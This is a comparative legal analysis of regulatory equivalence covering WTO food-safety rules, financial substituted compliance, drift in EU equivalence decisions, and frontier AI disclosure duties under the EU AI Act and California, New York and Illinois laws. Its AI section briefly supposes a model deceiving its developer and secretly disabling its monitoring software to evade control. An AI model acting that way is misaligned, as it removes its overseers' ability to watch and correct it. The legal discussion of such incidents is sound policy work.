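| Exporter 2: 120 seconds at 65°C, with cleaner farms | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 |
| Exporter 3: 150 seconds at 65°C, with dirtier farms | 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 |

Exporter 1 passes easily. Exporter 3 kills the same share of bacteria but sells milk with ten times too many. Exporter 2 has a weaker heating rule but equally safe milk, so whether it passes depends on whether the importing country compares heating rules or whole systems. Delev and Greaves Siew conclude that Article 4 obliges countries to accept individual measures, not whole systems of measures that work together. Under a decision on equivalence by the WTO's SPS committee, countries can accept whole systems but don't have to. The importing country might therefore be free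 to reject Exporter 2's heating rule without considering its farms.

### The importing country has to explain its own rule first

An exporting country can't show that it meets the importing country's level of protection unless that level has been stated. Under guidelines from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards, the importing country should therefore provide an objective basis of comparison by saying what its own measure achieves, which the exporting country then tries to match. The guidelines are not binding, but some trade agreements contain a similar duty. Under *Chapter 5* of the UK's trade agreement with New Zealand, the importing country must explain the objective and rationale of its measure if the exporting country asks. The importing country still makes the final decision.

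The choice of basis can decide whether an exporter qualifies. If the importing country in the milk example describes its rule as leaving 0.1 bacteria per litre, Exporter 2 qualifies. If it describes the same rule as killing all but one bacterium in 100,000, Exporter 2 fails, although its milk is just as safe.

Another problem arises when a country's stated level is stricter than what its own rules achieve. Suppose the importing country declares a limit of 0.01 bacteria per litre, but its own dairies still produce milk with 0.1. An exporter's milk with 0.05 contains fewer bacteria than the domestic milk but exceeds the declared limit. Delev and Greaves Siew cite another scholar, Scott, who reads the salmon ruling as allowing the importing country to refuse in this case.

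Delev and Greaves Siew reject that reading because it would let a country exclude foreign food by announcing a level of protection that it doesn't achieve itself. They also rely on the negotiating history and the committee's decision, under which equivalence does not require "duplication or sameness of measures" and the importing country should accept a measure with the same effect as its own. Their position is fairer, and it fits IOSCO's principle that a regulator should itself be able to achieve the outcome it demands. But the decision is guidance, and its weight in interpreting Article 4 is uncertain.

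Regan reaches a similar conclusion about Article 5.6, which prohibits measures that restrict trade more than necessary. He argues that an alternative measure need only match the importing country's stated level of protection or the level it actually achieves, whichever is lower, because matching the achieved level leaves the country no worse off and matching the stated level gives it all the protection it said it wanted.

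He also doubts that a regulator picks a level of risk and then looks for a rule that achieves it. A sensible regulator would compare the costs and benefits of several possible rules, and its choice would determine the level of protection. If he is right, many countries have no exact level in mind before someone asks. Having to state one is still useful, because it gives the exporting country a fixed target.

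### The poultry dispute

The best-known case on equivalence concerned American restrictions on poultry from China. A WTO panel reported on it in September 2010 but did not decide whether the two countries' rules were equivalent.

The United States imports poultry only from countries whose safety systems it has found equivalent to its own. *États-Unis* (2010), the French version of the WTO panel report, describes three steps in this procedure. The Food Safety and Inspection Service, part of the Department of Agriculture, first reviews the country's documents and inspects its system on site. The foreign government then certifies individual plants, and the Service regularly checks that the system remains equivalent.

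China applied in April 2004. In 2006 the agency accepted China's processing plants but not its slaughterhouses, because it was not satisfied with how China supervised slaughter. Chinese products therefore had to be made from birds slaughtered in the United States or another approved country. Trade did not begin, because China did not name the plants it wanted to certify until March 2008. By then Congress had prohibited the agency from spending money on any rule to admit Chinese poultry. Congress renewed the ban in March 2009 as Section 727 of a spending law, and China challenged that version.

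The United States argued that Section 727 was part of its equivalence procedure, so only Article 4 applied to it. On that reading, the United States would not have had to meet the requirement elsewhere in the SPS Agreement to justify the ban with a risk assessment. The panel disagreed, relying on the committee's decision on equivalence. It added that otherwise a country could announce an equivalence procedure, ignore every application and be immune from complaints about delay. The panel then found that the ban broke several WTO rules, mainly because it was not based on a risk assessment.

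The panel's point about delay is persuasive, and it would apply equally to a financial regulator that never answered a request. When WTO members adopted the report in October 2010, the United States complained that the panel should have analysed more carefully how Article 4 relates to the rest of the agreement (WTO 2010).

Regan thinks the panel missed the more interesting question of how to judge a country whose rules are good but whose enforcement may not be. Scientists can test whether salmonella harms people or whether heating kills it, but they can't use the same methods to find out whether Chinese inspectors do their jobs. The United States did have evidence about enforcement, including critical reports from the United Nations and the Asian Development Bank and a series of scandals over contaminated milk, eggs and pet food. Little of it concerned poultry, but Regan argues that a system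 that had failed so badly with other foods might well fail with poultry too.

American law required imported poultry to be wholesome, unadulterated and fit to eat, which the United States summarised as "safe". Both sides and the panel seem to have accepted this as a sufficiently precise level of protection. But it is a much less specific target for an exporting country than a limit on bacteria, and it leaves the importing country more room to refuse.

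Regan also distinguishes between "facilitative" and "exclusionary" systems. In a facilitative system, a producer from an unapproved country can still qualify by dealing directly with the importing country. In an exclusionary one, such as the American system for poultry, even an excellent producer cannot export there until its government wins approval. He doubts that Article 4 was meant to encourage exclusionary systems, because they would let an importing country ban safe food without giving a reason.

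By this standard, substituted compliance for swap dealers is facilitative, because a dealer can always follow the American rules instead. The EU's treatment of foreign clearinghouses is exclusionary, since ESMA can't recognise even a very safe clearinghouse until the Commission has accepted its country's rules.

### Why formal acceptance is rare

Delev and Greaves Siew count only 36 decisions recognising equivalence under the SPS Agreement since 1995, and 11 notifications of such decisions to the WTO committee. Exporters can often follow the importing country's rules instead, so these low figures don't prove that the duty to accept equivalent rules has failed. But nearly 10% of the trade concerns that governments have raised in the committee involve equivalence, so some demand for recognition is clearly unmet.

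One reason may be that an importing country can't easily accept only one partner's measures. The SPS Agreement requires members to negotiate about equivalence if another member asks, but not to reach an agreement. Once a country has accepted one partner's measures, it can't arbitrarily refuse another country that supplies equally good evidence, so a government that wants to favour a single ally has a reason not to accept any country's measures.

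Trust is another reason, and Australia and New Zealand show what it takes to build it. They accept each other's food safety standards under an arrangement that builds on their wider agreement to recognise each other's rules for goods. They settled many differences in advance by aligning their standards. Their regulators also work together to assess risks and consult regularly, so each understands why the other's remaining rules differ. According to Delev and Greaves Siew, the arrangement has reduced duplicate tests and inspections. That success depended heavily on aligned standards, and few pairs of countries are so close.

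### Why food is easier to judge than conduct

An importing country can get much of the evidence about a food's safety from the product itself. For example, it can buy a carton of the exporter's milk and count the bacteria without asking the foreign authority for anything. Unlike a financial crisis, this test can be repeated thousands of times.

Testing the product isn't always enough. If one carton in 1,000 is contaminated, an inspector who tests 100 cartons has about a 10% chance of finding a bad one, and would need to test about 3,000 to have a 95% chance. This is why food regulators also inspect farms and factories. In 2008 the United Nations' coordinator in China criticised the country for relying too much on tests of finished products and too little on audits.

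When a rule concerns how a firm behaves, the regulator has to depend even more on foreign inspectors. In 2017 the EU and the United States agreed to recognise each other's inspections of medicine factories for good manufacturing practice. Each side had to trust the other's regulatory system, because testing a sample of pills can't show whether a factory follows its procedures every day.

Some conduct rules have a measurable result, such as the CFTC's target for resuming business within a day of a disruption. But no test can measure a compliance officer's independence the way a laboratory counts bacteria. For reporting rules, a regulator can easily check that a report arrived on time, but it must decide what the report is supposed to achieve before it can judge whether a foreign report achieves the same thing.

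## How does a regulator notice that accepted rules have changed?

A regulator that accepts foreign rules judges them as they stand at the time, but legislators keep amending them. The CFTC published its EU determination for swap dealers on December 27, 2013. One of the laws it relied on was the EU's Capital Requirements Directive, and most of a new version was due to apply five days later, on January 1, 2014. The EU had also told the CFTC that it was revising MiFID and expected the new rules to apply by the end of 2015. The CFTC therefore needed a way to find out whether its findings still held as the rules changed.

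### Four kinds of drift

Regulatory drift is a change in either set of rules, or in their enforcement, after a regulator has found them comparable. The foreign rules may change, as when the UK amended its data protection law in 2025. The domestic rules may also change, and foreign rules that met the old standard may then fall short of the new one. Enforcement can weaken without any change to the rules, for example if the foreign authority loses half its inspectors.

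How a rule works in practice can also change while its text stays the same, because firms find a way around it or courts start to read it differently. British courts must still follow EU case law from before the UK's final exit, but since the end of 2023 they no longer have to interpret laws inherited from the EU in line with the general principles of EU law. The meaning of a British privacy rule could therefore gradually change without Parliament amending it.

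A regulator will notice drift only if it repeats at least part of its comparison. What it then finds depends on the method.

| What has changed | Repeating a rule-by-rule comparison | Repeating an outcomes-based assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign text | Reveals every amendment to a listed provision, important or not | Reveals an amendment if the regulator rereads the law or results get worse |
| Domestic text | Reveals every new requirement that has no foreign match | Reveals a gap if the regulator has updated its statement of the outcome |
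| Enforcement | Misses the change | Reveals the change if the regulator collects evidence on inspections and penalties |
| Practice under the same text | Misses the change | Reveals the change if the regulator studies what firms and courts do |

The right-hand column has so many conditions because financial regulators mostly infer outcomes from laws and institutions. A regulator that judged outcomes only from the text of the rules would notice that inspections had stopped no sooner than one that compared the rules line by line.

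### Who has to report or look for changes

The CFTC relies first on the applicant to report any material change to the information it submitted, including changes in supervision, and warns that the finding "may no longer be valid" as a result. This takes the CFTC little work, and the applicant knows the foreign law. But the applicant usually wants to keep the finding, and it has to decide for itself which changes are material. The arrangement is weaker when the applicant is a firm, as in Switzerland, where UBS applied. A bank may not know that its supervisor plans fewer inspections, and has little reason to complain if it does. The applicant's duty also doesn't cover changes in American law, which the CFTC has to track itself.

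Agreements between regulators are a second source of information. In 2013 the CFTC was negotiating agreements under which foreign supervisors would notify it of specified events and cooperate on visits to firms, though it acknowledged that the agreements could not override foreign secrecy laws. The SEC required similar agreements for its French order.

The SEC can also inspect French dealers itself to see how they behave in practice. If one dealer breaks a French rule, the order does not automatically end for the others, which is sensible because the SEC can learn little about a whole regime from one firm's failure. Several similar failures that the French authorities had missed would be much better evidence of weak enforcement.

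In 2019 the EU gave more of this work to its three supervisory authorities, ESMA, EIOPA and the European Banking Authority. Each must monitor the countries whose rules the Commission has found equivalent and send a confidential report every year to the Commission, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states. EIOPA had already visited Bermuda to check how the equivalence decision on Bermuda's insurance rules was working. Confidentiality may make foreign authorities more candid, but it also prevents outsiders from learning whether the Commission ignored a warning.

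The European Commission distinguishes this monitoring from a review, in which it re-examines every criterion and condition and may withdraw its decision. It can start a review if a foreign authority is slow to share information about new laws or supervisory practice.

Regular reviews can catch changes that nobody reported, but they are slow. If a regulator reviews a country every four years and a change is equally likely at any time, it will go unexamined for two years on average. An expiry date adds pressure to act, because the finding lapses if the regulator does nothing.

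### Credit ratings: when the domestic rules change

The EU's first repeals of equivalence decisions on credit rating agencies resulted from a change in its own law. A credit rating agency judges how likely a company or government is to repay its debts. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, EU banks and insurers can use a foreign agency's ratings for certain regulatory purposes if the agency obtains certification, which requires an equivalence decision for its home country, or if it uses endorsement. *EU to Strip Five Countries of Some Market Access Rights, FT Says*, from Bloomberg News, describes endorsement as a unit in the EU vouching for ratings produced elsewhere.

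In 2012 the Commission accepted the rules of nine jurisdictions. The EU tightened its own rules in 2013, but the new requirements counted towards equivalence only from June 1, 2018, which gave the other jurisdictions five years to adjust. On July 29, 2019, the Commission renewed its decisions on Hong Kong, Japan, Mexico and the United States, and repealed those on Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada and Singapore.

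The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/1277* (2019) acknowledges that Canada's rules still met the conditions originally set. Canadian regulators had proposed amendments in July 2017 to keep up with the EU, and ESMA advised that these would be enough if they became law by June 2018. The Canadians delayed the amendments, then put them on hold with no new date. In its general account of the repeals, the Commission says the countries decided not to change their laws "given the scale of activity to be covered", meaning that too little business depended on equivalence to justify new legislation.

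Some of the gaps the Commission found in Canada's rules could affect the quality of ratings. For example, the EU prohibits an agency from rating a company if a shareholder with more than 10% of the agency also owns more than 10% of the company. Canada had no such prohibition, only a general duty to have internal controls. Other gaps look more formal. Canadian law did not treat a rating outlook, a forecast of where a rating may move, as separate from the rating itself, but the Commission conceded that some Canadian provisions were broad enough to cover outlooks implicitly.

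The Commission reviewed these gaps one by one without estimating how much any of them affected Canadian ratings. It also objected that Canada's conflict-of-interest rules were "not as detailed or prescriptive" as the EU's, which fits poorly with its claim to compare results instead of wording.

The Commission could easily notice this drift because the EU itself had written the new rules and set the date. Even so, the outdated findings remained in force for more than 14 months after June 1, 2018. The delay probably did little harm, since the only countries A&O Shearman names as having certified agencies (Japan, Mexico and the United States) all kept their status. In *Ratings issued by credit rating agencies in Singapore* (2019), the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners reports that Singapore's regulator said the country's agencies already used endorsement and could continue to do so.

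Valdis Dombrovskis, a vice-president of the Commission, said the decision set "some kind of a precedent for monitoring adherence", according to MercoPress' *EU warns Argentina and Brazil on credit agencies ratings regulations* (2019). The futures industry association's *European Commission equivalence moves raise market access concerns* (2019) reports that some people saw the decision as a warning to British firms, which faced a possible no-deal Brexit that October. But withdrawing a status that few agencies used caused little disruption, so it doesn't show that the Commission would be as strict with London, where a withdrawal could disrupt much more business.

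### British data protection: when a decision expires

When the UK left the EU, it kept the EU's data protection rules but became free to change them. The Commission therefore gave its 2021 adequacy decision an expiry date of June 27, 2025. In October 2024 the British government introduced a bill to amend the rules, which became law eight days before the decision was due to expire. On June 24 the Commission extended the decision by six months. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/1226* (2025) explains that the Commission could assess British protection only once there was a "stable legal framework".

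The Commission renewed the decision on December 19, 2025, again eight days before the deadline. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/2574* (2025) records that the Commission examined what had changed since 2021 and treated its earlier assessment as valid for everything else. One change lets companies use personal data for certain listed purposes, such as preventing crime, without weighing the person's interests in each case. The Commission accepted this because all the purposes serve a public interest and companies can't use the provision for commercial ends. It also accepted looser limits on automated decisions, partly because people can still ask for a human to intervene.

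The Commission also looked at enforcement. The British regulator had handled about 40,000 complaints a year, roughly as many as when the UK was in the EU. Since 2021 it had issued 120 reprimands and 12 fines, including one of £12.7 million against a social media platform. A collapse in enforcement would show up in these figures, but a gradual decline would be harder to detect, because a small number of fines can mean either good compliance or lenient supervision. The Commission had better evidence that people could obtain redress. A tribunal that hears complaints about surveillance had ruled against several police forces and MI5, the domestic intelligence agency.

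The reassessment also widened the decision to reflect an improvement in the rules, which a regulator looking only for deterioration would have missed. In 2021 the Commission had excluded data covered by an exemption for immigration control, because an English court had just found the exemption unlawful. The government rewrote the exemption in 2022 and, after losing a second case, again in 2024. The Commission then dropped the exclusion.

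The renewed decision has a "sunset clause" (European Commission, 2025) and lasts until December 27, 2031, unless the Commission extends it again. The Commission should review it at least every four years, and the UK should promptly report changes in law and practice. If protection appears to have weakened, the UK will normally have up to three months to fix this before the Commission starts to suspend, repeal or narrow the decision.

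The expiry date made the Commission reassess British law after a major reform. But the Commission acted within days of each deadline, so until then companies had no formal assurance that they could keep sending data without other safeguards.

### Withdrawing too suddenly or too late

The harm from an outdated finding builds up over time, while most of the cost of withdrawing it suddenly comes at once. Suppose such a finding costs the public that a regulator protects €2 million a month in extra losses. Withdrawing it overnight would cost firms €60 million in interrupted business, but with a year's notice they could adapt for €10 million. Giving notice would then cost €34 million in total, including €24 million of harm during the year. Immediate withdrawal would make sense only if the finding did more than about €4.2 million of harm a month.

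The Commission can make withdrawal less disruptive by allowing a transition period for all or part of a decision. The Court of Justice allowed none when it struck down the Commission's decisions on data transfers to the United States in the two Schrems cases. Withdrawal is also less disruptive when firms have an alternative, as Singapore's rating agencies did and foreign swap dealers do. Foreign clearinghouses that need an equivalence decision to serve EU firms have no alternative.

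When a regulator's only remedy is to withdraw recognition and shut firms out of a market, it may also avoid looking for changes in the foreign rules, and it has a strong reason to call every change harmless. Smaller remedies make it easier to admit a problem. For example, the renewed decision on Britain lets the Commission add conditions or exclude only the transfers that have lost adequate protection.

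### Does a rule-by-rule record help?

A rule-by-rule record makes changes in the text easier to trace. The CFTC's 2013 determinations listed the foreign provisions it had accepted for each American requirement. When the EU amends one of those provisions, CFTC staff can look up which findings depend on it. If the CFTC had declared only that the two regimes achieved similar outcomes, its staff would have had to work out those connections again. The European Commission could limit its reassessment of British law because its 2021 decision had covered that law topic by topic.

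But such a record produces many false alarms. If it lists 100 foreign provisions and each has a 3% chance of being amended each year, the regulator can expect three amendments a year. If every amendment ended a finding, firms would lose part of their permission about every four months, often for no good reason. If the regulator instead only had to check whether the outcome still held, three checks a year would be modest work.

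A regulator also can't use the record to notice changes in laws it doesn't list. The statute that freed British courts from the general principles of EU law covered inherited EU law in general, so a list of data protection provisions would probably have left it out.

An outcomes-based finding is more likely than a rule-by-rule one to remain valid after harmless changes. When the EU replaced its Capital Requirements Directive, references to the old articles went out of date even where the duties stayed the same, but a finding about results could remain valid. The British data decision survived a substantial reform because the Commission did not require a "point-to-point replication" of EU rules.

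The same flexibility can let harmful changes through if the outcome is vague. The EU business continuity rules that the CFTC accepted called for recovery "in a timely manner". If the EU later allowed firms a week to recover, the CFTC would have trouble showing that its finding no longer held.

A regulator can also name in advance the changes that would undermine its finding. The UK is an associate member of an international forum that has its own privacy rules for sending data abroad. The Commission considers those rules too weak because they give people no enforceable rights. British law does not let companies rely on them alone, and the Commission warned that allowing this would undermine the protection it had accepted. Anyone who follows British law can watch for that change. But enforcement can weaken without a change in the law, so the regulator also has to keep collecting evidence on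 complaints, inspections and penalties.

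## What must frontier AI developers disclose in the EU and in the US?

Four laws require frontier AI developers to disclose how they handle severe risks: the EU's AI Act and statutes in California, New York and Illinois. In early December 2026, only the European and Californian duties were in force. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois's takes effect in stages from the same day. All four rely on similar documents, namely a safety framework, a report on each new model and prompt notice of serious incidents. They differ more in who can read the documents and what else developers must do.

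### A binding EU law and a voluntary code

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places special duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". These models can do many kinds of task and are capable enough to cause large-scale harm, for example to public health or security. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train it. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model doesn't pose such a risk, and the Commission can add models below the threshold. The duties apply to any developer that offers such a model in the EU, regardless of its revenue or home country.

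Article 55 of the Act gives these developers four duties:

- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate systemic risks
- keep track of serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models
- protect the model and the machines that hold it from theft and attack

The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking them. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models they released before the duties began.

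The article is short, so most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. A developer that signs the Code's chapter on safety and security agrees to write a safety framework and give the AI Office an unredacted copy. It has to consider at least four risks: loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Before it releases a model, it writes a report on its tests and explains why it considers the remaining risks acceptable. It agrees not to go ahead if it can't justify that conclusion. The AI Office normally gets the report by the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if the developer has sent an interim version.

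Developers can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must comply with Article 55. The Act lets a developer rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until the EU has a formal technical standard. A developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission other adequate means of compliance. When the Code appeared, Meta refused to sign it and xAI signed only the safety chapter, but the Act applies to both companies. A signatory that breaks a commitment in the Code doesn't automatically break the Act, though it loses its easiest evidence of compliance. Anyone comparing EU and American law therefore has to choose whether to use Article 55's four brief duties, which bind every such developer, or the detailed Code, which isn't binding by itself.

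### One text in three states

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

SB 53 concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

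A large developer must publish a safety framework describing its approach to ten topics, including the thresholds at which it considers a model's abilities dangerous, its mitigations, its use of outside evaluators, and how it protects a model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, which it can include in the "system card" that developers often publish about a new model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

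A smaller developer above the computing threshold must disclose much less. It must publish basic facts about each model, such as the release date and intended uses, and report critical safety incidents. SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large developers, so the law specifies no fine for smaller ones that ignore these duties.

New York repealed the first version of its law before it took effect and replaced it with one that closely follows California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final text on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's thresholds and definition of catastrophic risk, often word for word.

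Illinois also borrowed California's text but added a yearly outside audit, which no other state requires (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the framework and audit duties begin on January 1, 2028. Starting a year earlier, large developers must file disclosure statements with the state, and all frontier developers must protect whistleblowers.

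Lawyers disagree about how much the three laws have in common. Levi and colleagues describe Illinois's law as part of a patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and a de facto national standard. The second description is closer to the text of the laws, because a developer could use almost the same framework in all three states, though it would still have to meet different deadlines and report to different offices.

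| | EU: AI Act and Code | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: Safety Measures Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models presumed to pose systemic risk (above 10^25 operations), whatever their revenue | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same thresholds |
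| Safety framework | Code: full copy to the AI Office | Published; the developer must follow it | As in California, but must describe its methods "in detail" | As in California, from 2028 |
| Report at model release | Code: full report to the AI Office | Published; large developers summarise their risk assessments | As in California | As in California, with machine-readable summaries |
| Incident definition | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law. Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; certain deception of the developer | As in California | As in California |
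| Deadline | Code: 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger to life |
| Recipient of incident reports | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general |
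| Publication and redaction | Code: summaries, where needed to assess or mitigate risk, without sensitive details | Framework and release report, with redactions the developer must explain | As in California | As in California, plus a redacted audit report |
| Outside audit | No compliance audit; Code requires outside testing in most cases | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York |

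Because the computing thresholds differ, some developers have duties only in the EU. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU but falls outside all three state laws. A start-up with $100 million in revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations has every duty under Article 55, but only a smaller developer's duties under the state laws.

### Informing the regulator or informing the public

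Under the Code, developers disclose mainly to the AI Office, which receives the framework and each model report in full unless a national security law requires redactions. The Office must protect any trade secrets they contain. Developers need only publish a summary, and only "if and insofar as" publication helps to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The developer is the first to judge whether it does.

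In California, a developer must publish its framework and release report on its website. It can redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the missing text for five years. SB 53 doesn't require it to send that text to the Office of Emergency Services, so California's officials may at first have only the redacted versions that the public sees. New York's office can make rules requiring developers to submit their frameworks.

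The EU's regulator may therefore know more about a model than California's does, while the European public has a weaker right to information than Californians do. Which arrangement works better depends partly on who can evaluate the documents. A regulator with few technical staff gains a lot from letting outside researchers read them, but researchers can't evaluate a test whose method the developer has redacted.

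Some information stays confidential in the US as well. Incident reports and summaries about internal use are exempt from the states' public records laws. The public gets only a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about incidents, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

The summaries about internal use have no close match in the EU. Article 55 applies to models that a developer places on the EU market. The Code expects signatories to assess risks during development too, but the model report is due only when they release the model. California can therefore learn about the risks of a model that its developer uses for its own research and never sells.

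### Reducing risk or keeping promises

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, so a developer that accurately describes a danger but does nothing about it breaks the Act. The state laws require a developer to publish a framework and comply with it, so the developer sets most of the standard itself. A California Legislature analysis of SB 53 notes that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

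Suppose a developer's framework says that it will not release a model that scores above 20 on a test of how much it helps with biological weapons. A new model scores 30, and the developer releases it with no extra safeguards. The developer has broken SB 53, because it didn't follow its own framework, and has probably broken Article 55 as well. Now suppose the developer raises the limit to 40 before the release, and publishes the change and a justification within 30 days, as SB 53 requires. It may have complied with Californian law, but in the EU it would still have to show that it had mitigated the risk.

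The California Legislature found that the major developers had already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. SB 53 makes the promises in those frameworks binding. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. The drawback of making promises binding is that cautious lawyers will advise developers to promise less.

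The EU could fine a company with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The California figure is small compared with the cost of delaying a major model. A court could find several violations in one case, but the publicity may well worry the company more than the fine.

### What counts as an incident?

The states all use the same four categories of "critical safety incident". Three require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators narrowed some of the categories to events that cause harm.

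Three invented cases show how this definition differs from the EU's:

- A thief copies a model's weights, but nobody is hurt. Under the Code the developer has five days to report this as a serious cybersecurity breach. The states require no report, because stolen weights count only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury.
- A model secretly disables the software that monitors it at the developer's offices, and its staff find signs that it could evade their control with catastrophic results. All three state laws require a report. The AI Act's definition requires some harm, so the developer probably has nothing to report in the EU unless the event was also a serious cybersecurity breach.
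- A user poisons one person by following a model's instructions. Under the Code the developer has ten days to report the death. The states probably require no report, because the model stayed under control and the harm was far below the catastrophic level.

A developer that reported only what the EU requires could therefore miss an incident that matters to California, and the reverse is also true.

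The deadlines also start at different moments. California allows 15 days from "discovering" an incident, so a developer might argue that it discovered nothing until it finished investigating. In Illinois, the 72 hours start when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. In New York, they start either at that point or at a formal determination that an incident has occurred, and the law doesn't specify which applies if the dates differ.

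### Auditing the paperwork or testing the model

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as a move from self-reporting to independent verification. The auditor must decide whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties on frameworks, release reports and truthful statements. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls and list any material deviations. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings.

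The auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework can still pass. The outside evaluators under the Code instead test the model itself for dangerous abilities. A signatory can do without them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

The auditor may see all the unredacted documents it reasonably needs, but the developer can make it read them on site and restrict note-taking. The developer then publishes a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days and sends the same version to the state. Illinois officials can ask for access to the report, but again with redactions. So the auditor, which the developer chooses and pays, is the only outsider with a clear right to see the full documents.

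### California's clause on equivalent federal rules

SB 53 allows a limited form of substituted compliance. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose standards for reporting critical safety incidents are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. The federal document must also be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, but it doesn't have to require reports to California. The comparison therefore covers one category of rules, incident reporting, and a designation would not affect a developer's duty to publish a framework or a report on each model.

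A developer that wants to use the federal standard must first declare its intent to the Office. California then treats the developer as complying with the state's reporting rules to the extent that it meets the federal ones. This lasts until the developer withdraws its declaration or the Office revokes the designation. The Office must revoke the designation if the federal standard no longer qualifies.

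A developer that chooses to follow a designated federal standard violates California's SB 53 if it fails to meet that standard. For example, if the federal rule required a report within 48 hours and the developer reported after five days, it would break SB 53 even though it met California's own 15-day deadline. The SEC likewise kept the power to act against foreign dealers that break a home-country rule stricter than the American one.

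The clause is unusual because it accepts guidance, which may not be legally binding. The European Commission would reject non-binding guidance under its usual equivalence test. California can accept it because a developer's declaration makes the guidance enforceable under state law.

EU law can't qualify, even if its reporting rules closely match California's, because the Office may designate only "federal" documents, and the statute uses that word throughout for the United States government. Developers must describe how their frameworks incorporate international standards, so European work on standards can influence what they write, but it can't replace a Californian duty unless the legislature amends the designation clause. The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models have no clause for accepting American law either.

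New York and Illinois have similar clauses, also limited to federal documents. New York adds the condition that a developer using a federal standard must send the state a copy of each incident report at the same time as it reports to the federal authorities. This closes a gap in California's version, under which the state could accept a federal system and then receive no reports.

Illinois's clause is broader. Its agency "shall" designate federal documents that qualify, and a developer that follows one counts as complying with the whole Act, again to the extent that it meets the federal standard. To qualify, a federal document must address catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the Act and require outside audits at least as strict. These conditions don't mention whistleblowers or the publication of frameworks, both of which the Act covers. The agency would have to decide whether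 a federal document must cover them to be "substantially equivalent".

### Federal proposals so far

These clauses have had little to apply to, because Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported on December 2 that states were still acting without one. Congress has not overridden the state laws either. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, a White House framework for legislation, and a proposed Federal Trade Commission policy statement, none of which is a statute.

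Six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The accord covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary, so it creates no legal duty that a regulator could compare with its own rules.

The main bill in the House of Representatives is the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the version introduced in July would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The three state laws mainly cover these same subjects.

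On November 19 Lori Trahan, the Democrat among the bill's two sponsors, published an outline of a revised version that would override only state laws less protective than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that she may go ahead without her Republican co-sponsor. Democrats will control the House from January, when any bill that has not passed must start again.

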